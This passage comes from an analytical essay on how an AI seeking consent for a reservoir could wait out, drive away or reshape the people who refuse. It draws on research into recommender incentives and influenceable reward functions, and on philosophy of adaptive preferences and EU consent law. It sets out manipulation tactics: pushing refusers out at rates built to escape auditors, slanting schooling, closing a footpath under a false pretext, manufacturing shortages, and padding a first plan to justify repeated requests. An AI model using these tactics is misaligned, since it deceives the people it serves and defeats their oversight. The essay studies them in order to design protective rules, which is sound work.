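So far the AI has only waited for the population to change, but a learning system can also change its population itself. Researchers have studied this in simple simulations. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". Their main example is a news recommender rewarded for predicting what users will click. It can earn more reward by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

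They distinguish between an incentive that is present and one that is revealed. An incentive to drive users away is present if losing them would improve the system's performance, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training. It can stay hidden if the system learns only from the immediate result of each action and not from the later change in its audience.

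To find out which learning methods reveal such incentives, they built two "unit tests", tiny problems with an obvious right answer. In one, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows the program's reward.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always loses the program half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step. The designers set γ to 0, so the program should maximize only its present reward and always defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because it is then giving up present reward to improve its later situation. An AI that forgoes the smaller project to get a friendlier town makes the same kind of trade.

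The other test asks a program to predict two random numbers whose average is zero. The best prediction is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A program fails if it makes this deliberately bad prediction to make later predictions easier.

Ordinary learning methods almost always passed, but they often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. Failures were most common with large populations and frequent replacement. Each learner still had a γ of 0, but selection favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

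A second mechanism didn't require a long view. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it is probably receiving the reward for that earlier move, and the selection process can wrongly attribute that reward to cooperating now. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, made a similar error in 10 of 30 runs without any selection among learners. This happened only when the researchers set its starting conditions in a particular way. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

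A low γ therefore protects a consent rule less than it appears to. Suppose a company runs the same impatient AI in hundreds of towns and every ten years copies the versions that have built the most reservoirs. The company would be selecting for whatever behaviour leaves a town with fewer refusers, even though no version needs to plan ten years ahead.

Krueger and colleagues also built a crude model of a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article to show at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users become more interested in the topics they see. How often a type of user comes back depends on how much that type likes the top article. The model therefore includes both changes of mind and departures.

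With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. In a typical run, a single type of user made up the whole audience after a few hundred steps. At the same accuracy, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the chance to change their audience.

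The researchers built these effects into the model, so it can't show how strongly real recommenders change their audiences. The results also held only when the mix of users was roughly even at the start and changed faster than individual interests. Users in the simulation could stop coming, but they had no way to refuse consent.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called "context swapping". They moved each learner through several copies of the environment, so that it had usually left a copy before its actions there produced a benefit, which went to another learner instead. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time in some runs with few learners and very frequent replacement.

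Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in the news model. Once the copies had developed different audiences, a learner moved to another copy faced a different task, so swapping mainly hindered learning. Towns also develop differently, so rotating AIs between them might cause the same problem. Rotation would fail altogether if each AI wanted reservoirs to exist regardless of who built them.

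### Leaving by choice and being driven out

In the news model, users who find a better service look the same as users the recommender has driven away, because both stop coming. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) later studied the first kind of departure more closely in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, which models several services and several groups of users. Each group spends more time on the services that predict its tastes best, and each service adjusts to the users it has.

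Dean and colleagues prove that in every outcome that recovers from small disturbances, each group of users ends up with a single service. They also show that this can be good for users, and that having more services leads to better predictions. With only one service, the result can be much worse. They cite work from 2018 in which a system that minimised its average error served minority groups badly, and those groups then left.

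People in the valley could divide in the same way if there were other towns nearby. Those who dislike the plan would move to a town without one, and the AI's town would fill with people who agree, without anyone having to die. But a refuser's departure is weaker evidence that the outcome suits her than a user's switch to another service, because the user gets better recommendations for the same tastes, while the refuser loses the valley she was trying to protect.

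Driving refusers out is also far more effective than waiting for everyone to leave at the normal rate. Suppose the AI makes life just unpleasant enough that refusers leave at 4% a year while other residents still leave at 2%. If 5% of newcomers refuse, Rule B then allows the reservoir after about 22 years instead of 55. If 10% refuse, Rule B allows it after 30 years, whereas at the normal rate it never would. The AI would eventually succeed as long as fewer than about 18% of newcomers refused, because it would be removing refusers faster than they arrived.

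This would be hard to notice at first. About eight of the 200 refusers would leave in the first year instead of four, but even if the AI did nothing, eight or more would leave by chance in about one year in twenty. After five years, about 36 would have left instead of 19, a difference that chance would be unlikely to explain. An auditor could detect the difference, but only if someone other than the AI kept a list of who had refused and when each of them left.

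## Shaping the people who will be asked next

An auditor with such a list would find nothing wrong if the AI left all 200 refusers alone and influenced the newcomers instead. The wait depends heavily on q, the share of newcomers who refuse, and the AI can lower q years before it asks any of them to sign. When a woman who grew up in the town receives the form at 18, every statement on it can be true and she can be free to refuse, even if the AI has already influenced her answer.

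An AI that runs the town has many ways to shape the people who will be asked next. It can have the school take pupils sailing on a neighbouring town's reservoir every summer. It can put off mending the water mains, so that children grow up with rationing every August, or close the footpath into the valley for safety reasons, so that they never walk there. It can also advertise empty houses in angling magazines, which changes nobody's views but attracts people who already like lakes.

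Closing the footpath may do the most to shape those asked next, since people seldom miss a place they have never seen. A child who knows the valley only as a fenced-off wood will probably care less about losing it than a farmer who has walked there every day. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described something similar among researchers in his field. Each generation took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so a decline spread over several careers looked small to all of them.

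### Adaptive preferences

In philosophy, an adaptive preference is a desire that has adjusted to what is available. The term comes from Jon Elster, who modeled it on the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In Elster's account, the fox doesn't notice its desire changing. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this change as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A Stoic who trains himself to want less also fits his desires to the world, but he does so on purpose.

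Elster used the fox against theories that judge a society by whether people get what they want. By that measure, the fox is no worse off without the grapes, although he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. A consent rule has the same weakness, because it counts the newcomer's yes regardless of how the fence across the footpath shaped it.

Martha Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She defends a list of things that are central to any human life, including some that many women throughout history haven't wanted for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences are irrational or unconscious. She defines them as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, form under conditions that don't favour flourishing, and might change if the person examined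 them and lived in better conditions.

The newcomers in the town mostly fall outside Khader's definition, because a person can flourish beside a lake. If anything, the definition is easier to use against the refusers. An AI that wanted the reservoir could argue that people who have put up with dry taps for decades have merely adapted to having too little water, so their refusals shouldn't count. The concept is useful for protecting people from their circumstances, but it is risky when used by a party that controls those circumstances and wants a particular answer.

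Not everyone who gives in under bad conditions has an adaptive preference. The thesis *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who can't feed her daughter and sees that the girl will survive only by marrying a man with money. The thesis argues that a forced choice like this is not an adaptive preference, which is a psychological trait. A farmer who signs because the AI has let her road decay may love the valley as much as ever. If the AI mended the road, she would want her signature back, whereas a neighbour whose preferences had changed might not.

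That suggests a test, which Elster also proposed, for telling adaptation from learning. If a person's old preference returns when the old options do, the new one was probably an adaptation, whereas a preference based on learning should survive the change. The town could reopen the footpath for a few years before asking anyone to sign. But this works poorly for people who grew up after the path closed, since they have no earlier preference to return to, and nobody can run the test once the valley is under water.

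Asking people whether a new view feels like their own doesn't settle the matter either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for harmful patterns in real conversations with chatbots, gives criteria for when an AI has distorted a user's values. It exempts "genuine moral learning", in which the user reflects on the AI's perspective and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. The exemption is reasonable for a single conversation, because the user still remembers what they thought an hour ago. But a student who has been taught a view over thirteen years of schooling will feel that it is authentic, whether the school taught her to think or only to like lakes.

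### A model in which the AI can change the person who scores it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which one fixed reward function scores everything the agent does. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has five parts:

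M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of world states, Θ is the set of cognitive states, and A is the set of actions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to s′ and the person from cognitive state θ to θ′, so one action can change both. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to moving from s to s′ through action a.

Two versions of the same person can therefore score the same event differently, and the model does not specify whose score should count. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every version of the person that the AI could bring about.

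In their main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores being shown more at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, and inaction scores zero. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns

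−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

This is positive for any horizon longer than two steps, so the AI makes Bob a conspiracy theorist even though he would have hated the idea. Discounting does little to prevent this. If the AI discounts by γ at each step and never stops, the total is −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), which is positive whenever γ is above one half.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could also represent the combined preferences of a society. If each step in Bob's example were a 25-year generation, a yearly γ above about 0.973 would be enough to make influence worthwhile for the AI. An AI with such a γ would accept one generation's fury to gain the approval of every later generation.

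If Bob could make his −100 larger to reflect how much he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist and how many years he would spend as one, the other Bob could raise his figure too, and so on without end.

We also can't tell from the numbers whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues keep the mathematical structure but change the story to an AI personal trainer, whose nudges turn a tired person into an energetic one who wants to be nudged. Many people who object to Bob's AI would happily hire the trainer. The formulas don't include whatever distinguishes these two cases, or whatever distinguishes a good school from the one the waiting AI would run.

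### Long and short horizons

Bob returns to his old self when the AI stops, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about changes that can't be undone. It covers cases with two reward functions and no chance events, where the AI can switch the person from the first function to the second but never back. If the long-run average reward after the switch can exceed the best long-run average without it, every optimal policy with a long enough horizon makes the switch. This holds however much the person hates being changed, because a one-time loss of any size has little effect on the average reward over enough steps.

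Shortening the horizon removes influence that takes many steps to achieve or to be rewarded, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. In another of their examples, clickbait gets a recommender more reward now but leaves the user disillusioned with its recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next step recommends clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon can account for the user's later disillusionment and avoid clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

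There can also be more than one cut-off. In a worked example from their appendix, influence is worthwhile only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested the agent at 5 and 20 steps would conclude that it was safe. They also construct a contrived case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one.

### Eight ways to choose the scorer

A natural response to Bob's case is to score everything by his initial preferences, so that the AI gains nothing by changing them for its own sake. This works if Bob starts out as his ordinary self. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI keeps him one. If he then comes to his senses by chance, the best policy by his initial preferences is to show him more conspiracy theories until he relapses. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every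 year may not help, because he is likely to say he wants to stay as he is.

Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences can even lead it to push the person away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10, but the AI keeps him writing because his former self would have approved.

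They compare eight objectives in all. The table shows what the best policy under each does to Bob, who starts as his natural self, and to the would-be poet.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | The would-be poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Left alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Pushed into poetry until the last step |
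| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been without the AI | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence on his preferences allowed | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
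| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become must like the result at least as much as inaction | Left alone | Left alone |

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD leave both men alone without the designer having to pick the right version of each, and they do it by having the AI do nothing. ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". Among the policies that every version accepts, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between accepting an AI that is often too cautious to be useful and judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

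The eight objectives weren't designed with waiting in mind, but applying them to the town reveals another problem. The paper defines influence by comparing how people's preferences develop under the AI with how they would develop if the AI did nothing. An AI that leaves the valley empty for 55 years is doing nothing, so by this definition it has influenced nobody. It could satisfy even the constrained objective by waiting for opinion to drift and then building, provided the reservoir didn't then change people's views.

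Scoring by initial preferences would stop it if the town initially refuses. ParetoUD would too, because the refusing town is one of the versions that must find the result no worse than inaction. Both objectives protect the valley through the same lock-in that traps Bob, so neither would ever allow the reservoir, even if every descendant of the refusers wanted it for good reasons of their own.

The definition also requires some action that counts as doing nothing, and an AI that already runs the town may not have one. If it stops running the school, for example, the children grow up without lessons.

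### Limits on influence, and evidence from people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on this work. They object that inaction always passes ParetoUD, so that in real situations the rule would probably recommend inaction most of the time. Since an AI that deals with people can't avoid influencing them, they would rather limit the influence than forbid it. They propose five constraints on how a person changes:

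- *Inner coherence*: the AI shouldn't set a person's wants, goals and values at odds with one another.
- *Reflective endorsement*: she should approve of what happened when she looks back.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some reference policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: her factual errors shouldn't grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: when the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

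A patient AI with a good school could meet most of these constraints. Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of the period, when the town consists of people who like the reservoir. An honest school wouldn't make anyone's factual errors worse. The last constraint applies when the AI is unsure of people's preferences, but an AI that has taught the residents since they were five may know their preferences very well.

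Bounded influence is harder to evade. Kanwal and Tran describe part of it as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula caps the size of the gap from the reference policy at every step, so the AI can't escape it by going slowly. Near a threshold, though, even a small gap can decide whether the AI may build. Suppose 2% of the town turns over each year and 11% of newcomers would refuse if the AI had no interest in the reservoir. On average, the share of refusers would then never fall to the 10% that Rule B requires. If the school lowers that 11% to 9%, the AI can build after 120 years, when the share of refusers is still less than two percentage points below what it would have been.

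The choice of reference policy also matters. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education it might be a human tutor rather than no intervention. They concede that leaving people alone is a poor standard where their preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction.

Experiments on how AI changes preferences have lasted minutes or weeks, not childhoods. The most relevant may be the one reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then assigned one or the other at random. After five minutes of conversation, people who had talked to the AI were more willing to choose it in future, including those who had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI and away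 from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

If this carried over to larger matters, overriding people's refusal of something small could weaken their refusal of something larger. For example, residents might be readier to accept a reservoir after an AI had dug a pond against their wishes. But the evidence comes from a five-minute chat, so this is a large extrapolation.

Other results are mixed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifts in moral judgement that persisted after 14 days. By contrast, *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. By September 2025, 76% of them were using AI more often, yet 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. The researchers had shown them the old description first, which probably made it easier to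 agree, but two years of heavier use had evidently changed few people's preferences.

### Consent from people who would not otherwise exist

Some of the people who eventually say yes may exist only because of the AI's decisions. A child develops from one particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had met a year later, they would have had a different child. The bus timetable and the housing plan affect who meets whom, and after a few generations hardly anyone born in the town would have existed under a different plan.

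Parfit named this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). People who say they were harmed usually mean that they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone whose life is worth living can't say this of a policy without which she would never have been born. If the AI's plan produced a generation that welcomes the reservoir, it is hard to find anyone in that generation whom the plan harmed. The people who would have lived instead don't exist, so they can't complain either.

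Parfit's own response was to compare outcomes without asking whom they harm. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. This principle explains what is wrong with using up resources that later generations need. It explains much less about the town, because it ignores where people's opinions came from and compares only how well they live, and people who grow up agreeing with the AI may live as well as people who would have refused.

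The non-identity problem is a weaker excuse for the AI than it seems, however, because most of the shaping happens after birth. A girl starting school already exists, and she would be the same person whether the AI gave her a fair education or a slanted one. She can therefore complain about a slanted education in the ordinary way, even if she would not have been born under a different bus timetable. The refusers were alive before the plan began, so any complaint they have about how the AI made their refusal irrelevant doesn't depend on who was born afterwards.

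The timing no longer helps with designed beings. In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), an animal bred to want to be eaten, and to be able to say so, comes to the table and recommends its own shoulder. When one guest is appalled, another replies that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. The animal can't complain that somebody changed its preference, because it has always wanted to be eaten.

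Philosophers have taken both guests' sides when the designed being is a machine. Steve Petersen has argued that building robots that truly want to do people's chores need not wrong the robots. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) worry about the temptation to create an AI with human-level moral standing that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its makers. They think such an AI should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the ones its designers gave it. By their standard, the breeders discredited the animal's consent by leaving it no way to reach a different answer.

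Digital minds would also make consent easy to produce. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software could reproduce far faster than people, since making another mind only means copying it. The 1,000 agreeing newcomers who could outvote the refusers under Rule B might take decades to arrive if they were human, but if the rule counted digital residents, copying one enthusiast 1,000 times might take an afternoon. Copying would still not get around Rule A.

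Excluding digital minds from the reference population would solve the problem, but it would ignore minds whose interests might matter. A narrower rule could exclude only residents whom the AI, or anyone acting for it, had created or selected because they would agree. That rule would also cover the advertisements in the angling magazines. It would be just as hard to enforce, because somebody would have to show why the AI had placed them.

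### All upbringing shapes values

The obvious reply is that outside influences shape everyone's values. No child chooses her first language, religion or idea of a good view, and schools teach tolerance and fairness on purpose. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that technological systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral. If shaping people's values invalidated their consent, nobody's consent would be valid, and the refusers' refusals would be invalid too, since they may have learned them from their parents.

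This reply is correct but incomplete. It rules out any standard that requires newcomers to be free of influence. But parents, teachers, neighbours and newspapers usually influence a child in different ways, and few of them are waiting to ask for her consent. In the town, one agent may run the school, plan the roads and collect the consent forms. If that agent has spent her whole childhood preparing her to say yes, her consent is weak evidence that the reservoir is a good idea.

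The law loosely limits how far even parents may go in shaping their children. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade. The philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the case in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) and argued that adults hold some of a child's future choices in trust until she can make them herself. A school that slowly removes one answer to a question she will face at 18 breaks that trust, whichever answer it removes.

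One proposed test is whether the process is open to correction. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, by Nora Ammann, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges a change by how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A man who is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, and goes to concerts until he loves it, passes easily, while someone whom a cult has drugged into loving it does not. Children fall in between because they can't direct their own schooling, so somebody else has to be able to correct it for them. An elected school board could do that for a while, but after forty years its members would be former pupils, with values shaped by the schooling they were supposed to correct.

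Access to opposing views is easier to check. An inspector can see whether the school library holds the refusers' objections and whether pupils visit the valley as well as the lake. But a school could meet this standard with a pamphlet that nobody opens, and as the refusers die the town loses the people who could answer pupils' questions. Under a stricter standard, 16-year-olds would take an exam on the best case against the reservoir, and poor marks would count as a sign that the school had failed.

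An influence passes the disclosure test if it would still work once people knew about it. Closing the footpath "for safety" would probably fail, because parents who learned the real reason would take their children into the valley at weekends. The sailing trips might well pass, since sailing is fun whatever the school's motives. The test is limited because it detects only influence that relies on secrecy, however strong other kinds may be. Shi and colleagues told participants before each conversation whether their partner was a human or an AI, and the participants' preferences still shifted. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking to an AI briefly moved people's stated values towards personal concerns, and their opinions of the AI didn't predict whose values had moved.

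Another proposal is that the AI should give people information without caring what they end up wanting. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews this idea and many others, and finds that none reliably separates good counsel from manipulation. It objects that an AI can't explain anything difficult unless it cares whether the listener ends up understanding, and that beliefs and desires are too entangled for the AI to care about one and ignore the other. It also warns that an AI that relies on people's own sense of what counts as manipulation could gradually shift that sense.

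For a single question such as the reservoir, the two may be easier to separate. A teacher can work hard to make sure pupils understand dams, droughts and what the valley meant to the people who farmed it, without having a stake in how they vote at 18. The waiting AI has a stake, which is a good reason for the town to let someone else run the school. The same tests apply to the refusers if they raise their children to hate the reservoir and keep them away from anyone who wants it.

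## Rules that keep a refusal in force

If somebody else ran the school, the AI would still want the reservoir and could still outlast the 200. A designer who can't change what the AI wants can reword the rule so that old refusals still count. Each rewording blocks at least one way to get the reservoir, but several make another way more tempting.

### Fixing the list of people who count

Rules A and B count whoever lives in the town on the day the AI builds. A designer could instead fix the reference population on the day of the first request:

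*The AI may not build unless 90% of the people who lived here when it first asked have agreed.*

Suppose the list keeps all 1,000 names, including those of people who later die or leave. The AI has 800 signatures and needs 900, so 100 of the 200 original refusers must agree before they die. A refuser's death no longer helps the AI meet the requirement, and neither does the arrival of new supporters, however many. Once more than 100 refusers have died without agreeing, the rule permanently forbids the reservoir.

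A fixed list works badly if the designer removes people who die. Refusers and supporters die at about the same rate, so the share of refusers stays at roughly 20% until few survivors remain, when it can vary widely by chance. With ten survivors, there is a 38% chance that at most one is a refuser. When the last survivor dies, the list is empty, and the AI may flood the valley even if every newcomer objects.

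Newcomers have no say under either version. The designer can give them one by requiring separate approval from the people on the original list and from current residents, but then either group can block a reservoir that the town badly needs.

The AI also decides when to first ask for consent. It could spend thirty years on sailing trips and advertisements in angling magazines before asking anyone, and the list would then consist of people it had prepared. Fixing the list on the day somebody gives the AI its objective would be safer.

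### Refusals that outlast the refuser

Call a refusal *standing* if it still counts after the refuser has died, left or stopped answering. The wording could be:

*A refusal counts until the person who made it withdraws it while competent to do so.*

If a refuser has dementia, the last few words prevent the AI from getting a signature from their son instead. Under Rule A, the project ends for good as soon as one refuser dies without withdrawing their refusal.

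If refusals stand after people leave, the effect on Rule B depends on whether consents do too. Suppose again that 20 newcomers arrive each year, that 5% of them refuse, and that nobody changes their mind. If everyone's last answer stands, each year adds 19 consents and one refusal. The share of consents among everyone ever asked reaches 90% after 100 years, compared with 55 years under the ordinary rule. An agent with a yearly γ of 0.99 would value the reservoir at 36.6 units and take the smaller project. If refusals stand but consents lapse when people leave, the share of consents never rises above the initial 80%, because refusals accumulate.

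With standing refusals, a refuser's death no longer helps the AI as it did under the original rules, because it makes the refusal permanent. The AI therefore has a reason to provide good medical care. But it also has to persuade refusers before they die, so it may press hardest on the oldest and frailest residents, whom it would previously have left in peace. A designer who adopts standing refusals therefore needs a limit on asking as well.

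A refusal lasts only as long as somebody keeps a record of it. Schöttle and Calabro (2025) point out in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact* that a website has to store a visitor's refusal of cookies in a cookie. A visitor who deletes her cookies after every session, perhaps because she cares about privacy, also deletes her refusals and sees the banner again. The town could have the same problem if it replaced its AI in year 30 and lost the old system's files. The new system would have no record that 1,000 people had ever answered, so somebody other than the AI has to keep the register.

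### Passing a refusal to someone living

A standing refusal can't respond to new facts after its maker dies. A designer could let someone else respond:

*When a refuser dies, the power to withdraw the refusal passes to a person or body the refuser has named.*

Heirs are the obvious people to take over a refusal, but they may live far away and prefer the money. The number of heirs also matters, as does whether one can withdraw the refusal alone. Suppose a refuser leaves three children, each with an independent 20% chance of being willing to withdraw it. If any one of them can do so, the chance that the refusal is withdrawn is 49%. If all three must agree, the chance is under 1%.

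Someone who refuses can give a trustee reasons as well as a name. American landowners already do something like this with conservation easements, which give a charity or public body the right to prevent development on a piece of land, usually permanently, even if the land changes hands. A resident who objected only to ten years of construction noise could instruct her trustee to withdraw the refusal if the AI found a quiet way to build. A neighbour whose parents are buried in the valley could instruct the trustee to maintain the refusal regardless of how the AI planned to build.

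Handing the refusals to trustees reduces the number of people the AI has to outlast. If a board of seven holds the refusals, decides by majority and replaces one member a year, whoever makes the appointments can control it within four years. A residents' association has the same weakness, though its members can argue with one another and change their answer for their own reasons. Neither arrangement protects anyone if the AI chooses the members or pays for the office.

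### Limits on asking again

The simplest protection for living refusers is a waiting period:

*After a refusal, neither the AI nor anyone acting for it may ask that person again for a set time.*

The table uses the earlier assumption that each request has a 1% chance of producing a signature. Rule B requires 100 of the 200 refusers to sign, which takes 69 requests.

| Minimum gap between requests | Time until 100 have signed | Lowest yearly γ at which the wait pays |
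|---|---|---|
| One month | 6 years | 0.85 |
| Four months | 23 years | 0.96 |
| Six months | 35 years | 0.97 |
| One year | 69 years | 0.987 |
| Seven years | 483 years | 0.998 |

If the gap between letters is longer than about ten months, replacement becomes the quicker way to satisfy Rule B, since deaths and departures would do so in 55 years anyway. A longer gap still means people get fewer letters. It could even help an AI that had been annoying everyone, if residents are more willing to listen when they hear from it once a year.

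The seven years in the last row come from the Northern Ireland Act 1998, which requires at least that long between referendums on leaving the United Kingdom. European data law currently sets no fixed time that websites must wait before asking again, though France's data protection authority recommends remembering a refusal for six months.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a mandatory wait before websites could repeat a refused request for cookie consent, as part of a package of changes to data law called the Digital Omnibus. According to Schöttle and Calabro, Article 88a(4) of the proposal would let people refuse cookies with a single click, and a website that received a refusal could not ask again "for the same purpose" for at least six months. If the person consented, the website could not ask again for as long as it could lawfully rely on that consent, a period with no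 fixed end.

The gap is meant to address the same problem that worries the reservoir's opponents. In May, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, discussed a draft noting that people who face a new request at every visit "may consent just in order to avoid repeating requests".

The wait before a site can ask again has since shrunk. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* describes a compromise text that still set it at six months. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that this position deletes Article 88a and sets the wait at four months.

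None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists two committees as jointly responsible for the proposal, and Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments there. Parliament can begin negotiations with the Council only after it adopts its position, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects in February 2027.

The Council also deleted Article 88b, which came closer to a standing refusal than any waiting period does. It would have let people set their answer once in their browser, and websites other than media services would have had to respect that answer. In a joint statement published by Lewiatan (2026), business chambers had asked for the article's deletion and called the mechanism technically outdated. The privacy group noyb named Germany, France and Poland among the countries that pushed for the change, according to PPC Land.

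Whether a waiting period works depends on what counts as the same question. Schöttle and Calabro doubt that "the same purpose" will be easy to interpret for services with several overlapping functions. The town's AI could ask about a reservoir in January, a flood basin in February and a boating lake in March, all in the same valley. A better rule would define the question by its effect, so that one refusal covers every plan that would flood the valley.

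### New facts or new terms

A waiting period still lets the AI send the same letter 69 times. Another rule would require it to have something new to say:

*After a refusal, the AI may ask again only if the plan or the facts have changed in a way that bears on the refusers' reasons.*

English planning law gives a refusal limited protection against repeat applications. Under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, a local authority can decline to consider an application if the government has rejected a similar one on appeal in the past two years and nothing significant has changed since.

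In the town, this rule stops an AI from relying on people getting tired or pressing the wrong button. It also makes the AI find out why people object, because it can't show that a change bears on their reasons without knowing what those reasons are. The rule works against residents who change their minds without any new facts, so it should restrict only the AI's questions and leave those residents free to go to the town hall and say they've changed their minds.

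An AI could get around this rule by deliberately making its first plan bad. If it first proposes a dam twice as high as necessary, it can make dozens of concessions and send another round of letters after each one. It could also create the new facts itself, for example by putting off repairs to the water mains and then reporting a water shortage five years later. Someone other than the AI therefore has to judge whether anything has really changed.

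### Withdrawal, and agents that miss it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. For the town, the rule might read:

*Anyone who has signed may withdraw as easily as they signed, at any time until building starts.*

This rule undoes signatures that people gave in a weak moment, provided they have time to reconsider. It could require each signature to stand for a year before it counts, which would probably be long enough for most of the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured to fade. However, that would delay every project by a year, even those that everybody wants.

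Withdrawal also has to reach whoever is acting on the consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports a workshop of thirty experts held in March 2026, warns that when several agents share a task, some may not learn of a withdrawal and may carry on as if the consent were still in effect. A failed task can also leave personal data with a third party. In the workshop's example, an agent trying to book a table gives a user's address to one restaurant, the booking falls through, and the restaurant still has the address. The experts were predicting these problems and did not report observed cases.

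Their suggestions include hard-coded gates around certain actions and proof of identity for sensitive decisions. They also think asking people to approve every step would fail, because people would learn to click without reading, as they do with cookie banners. In the town, the digging agent can address both concerns by checking an up-to-date register before each irreversible step, without disturbing residents.

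The most general account of consent between agents is by Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, who considers software agents acting for different people under shared norms. If Alice's agent wants to post a photograph of her with friends, it needs the friends' consent too. Singh adapts three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas for judging whether such consent is valid:

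- *Objective*: the person performs an observable act of consent, and nobody coerces them.
- *Subjective*: they are mentally fit, pay attention, mean to consent, and have true beliefs that include the relevant facts.
- *Practical*: the norms allow the consent, and the party receiving it neither dominates nor misleads the person giving it.

The practical standard is a serious obstacle for an AI that runs the whole town. If controlling people's roads, housing and clinic counts as dominating them, no resident can validly consent to the reservoir, however much they want it.

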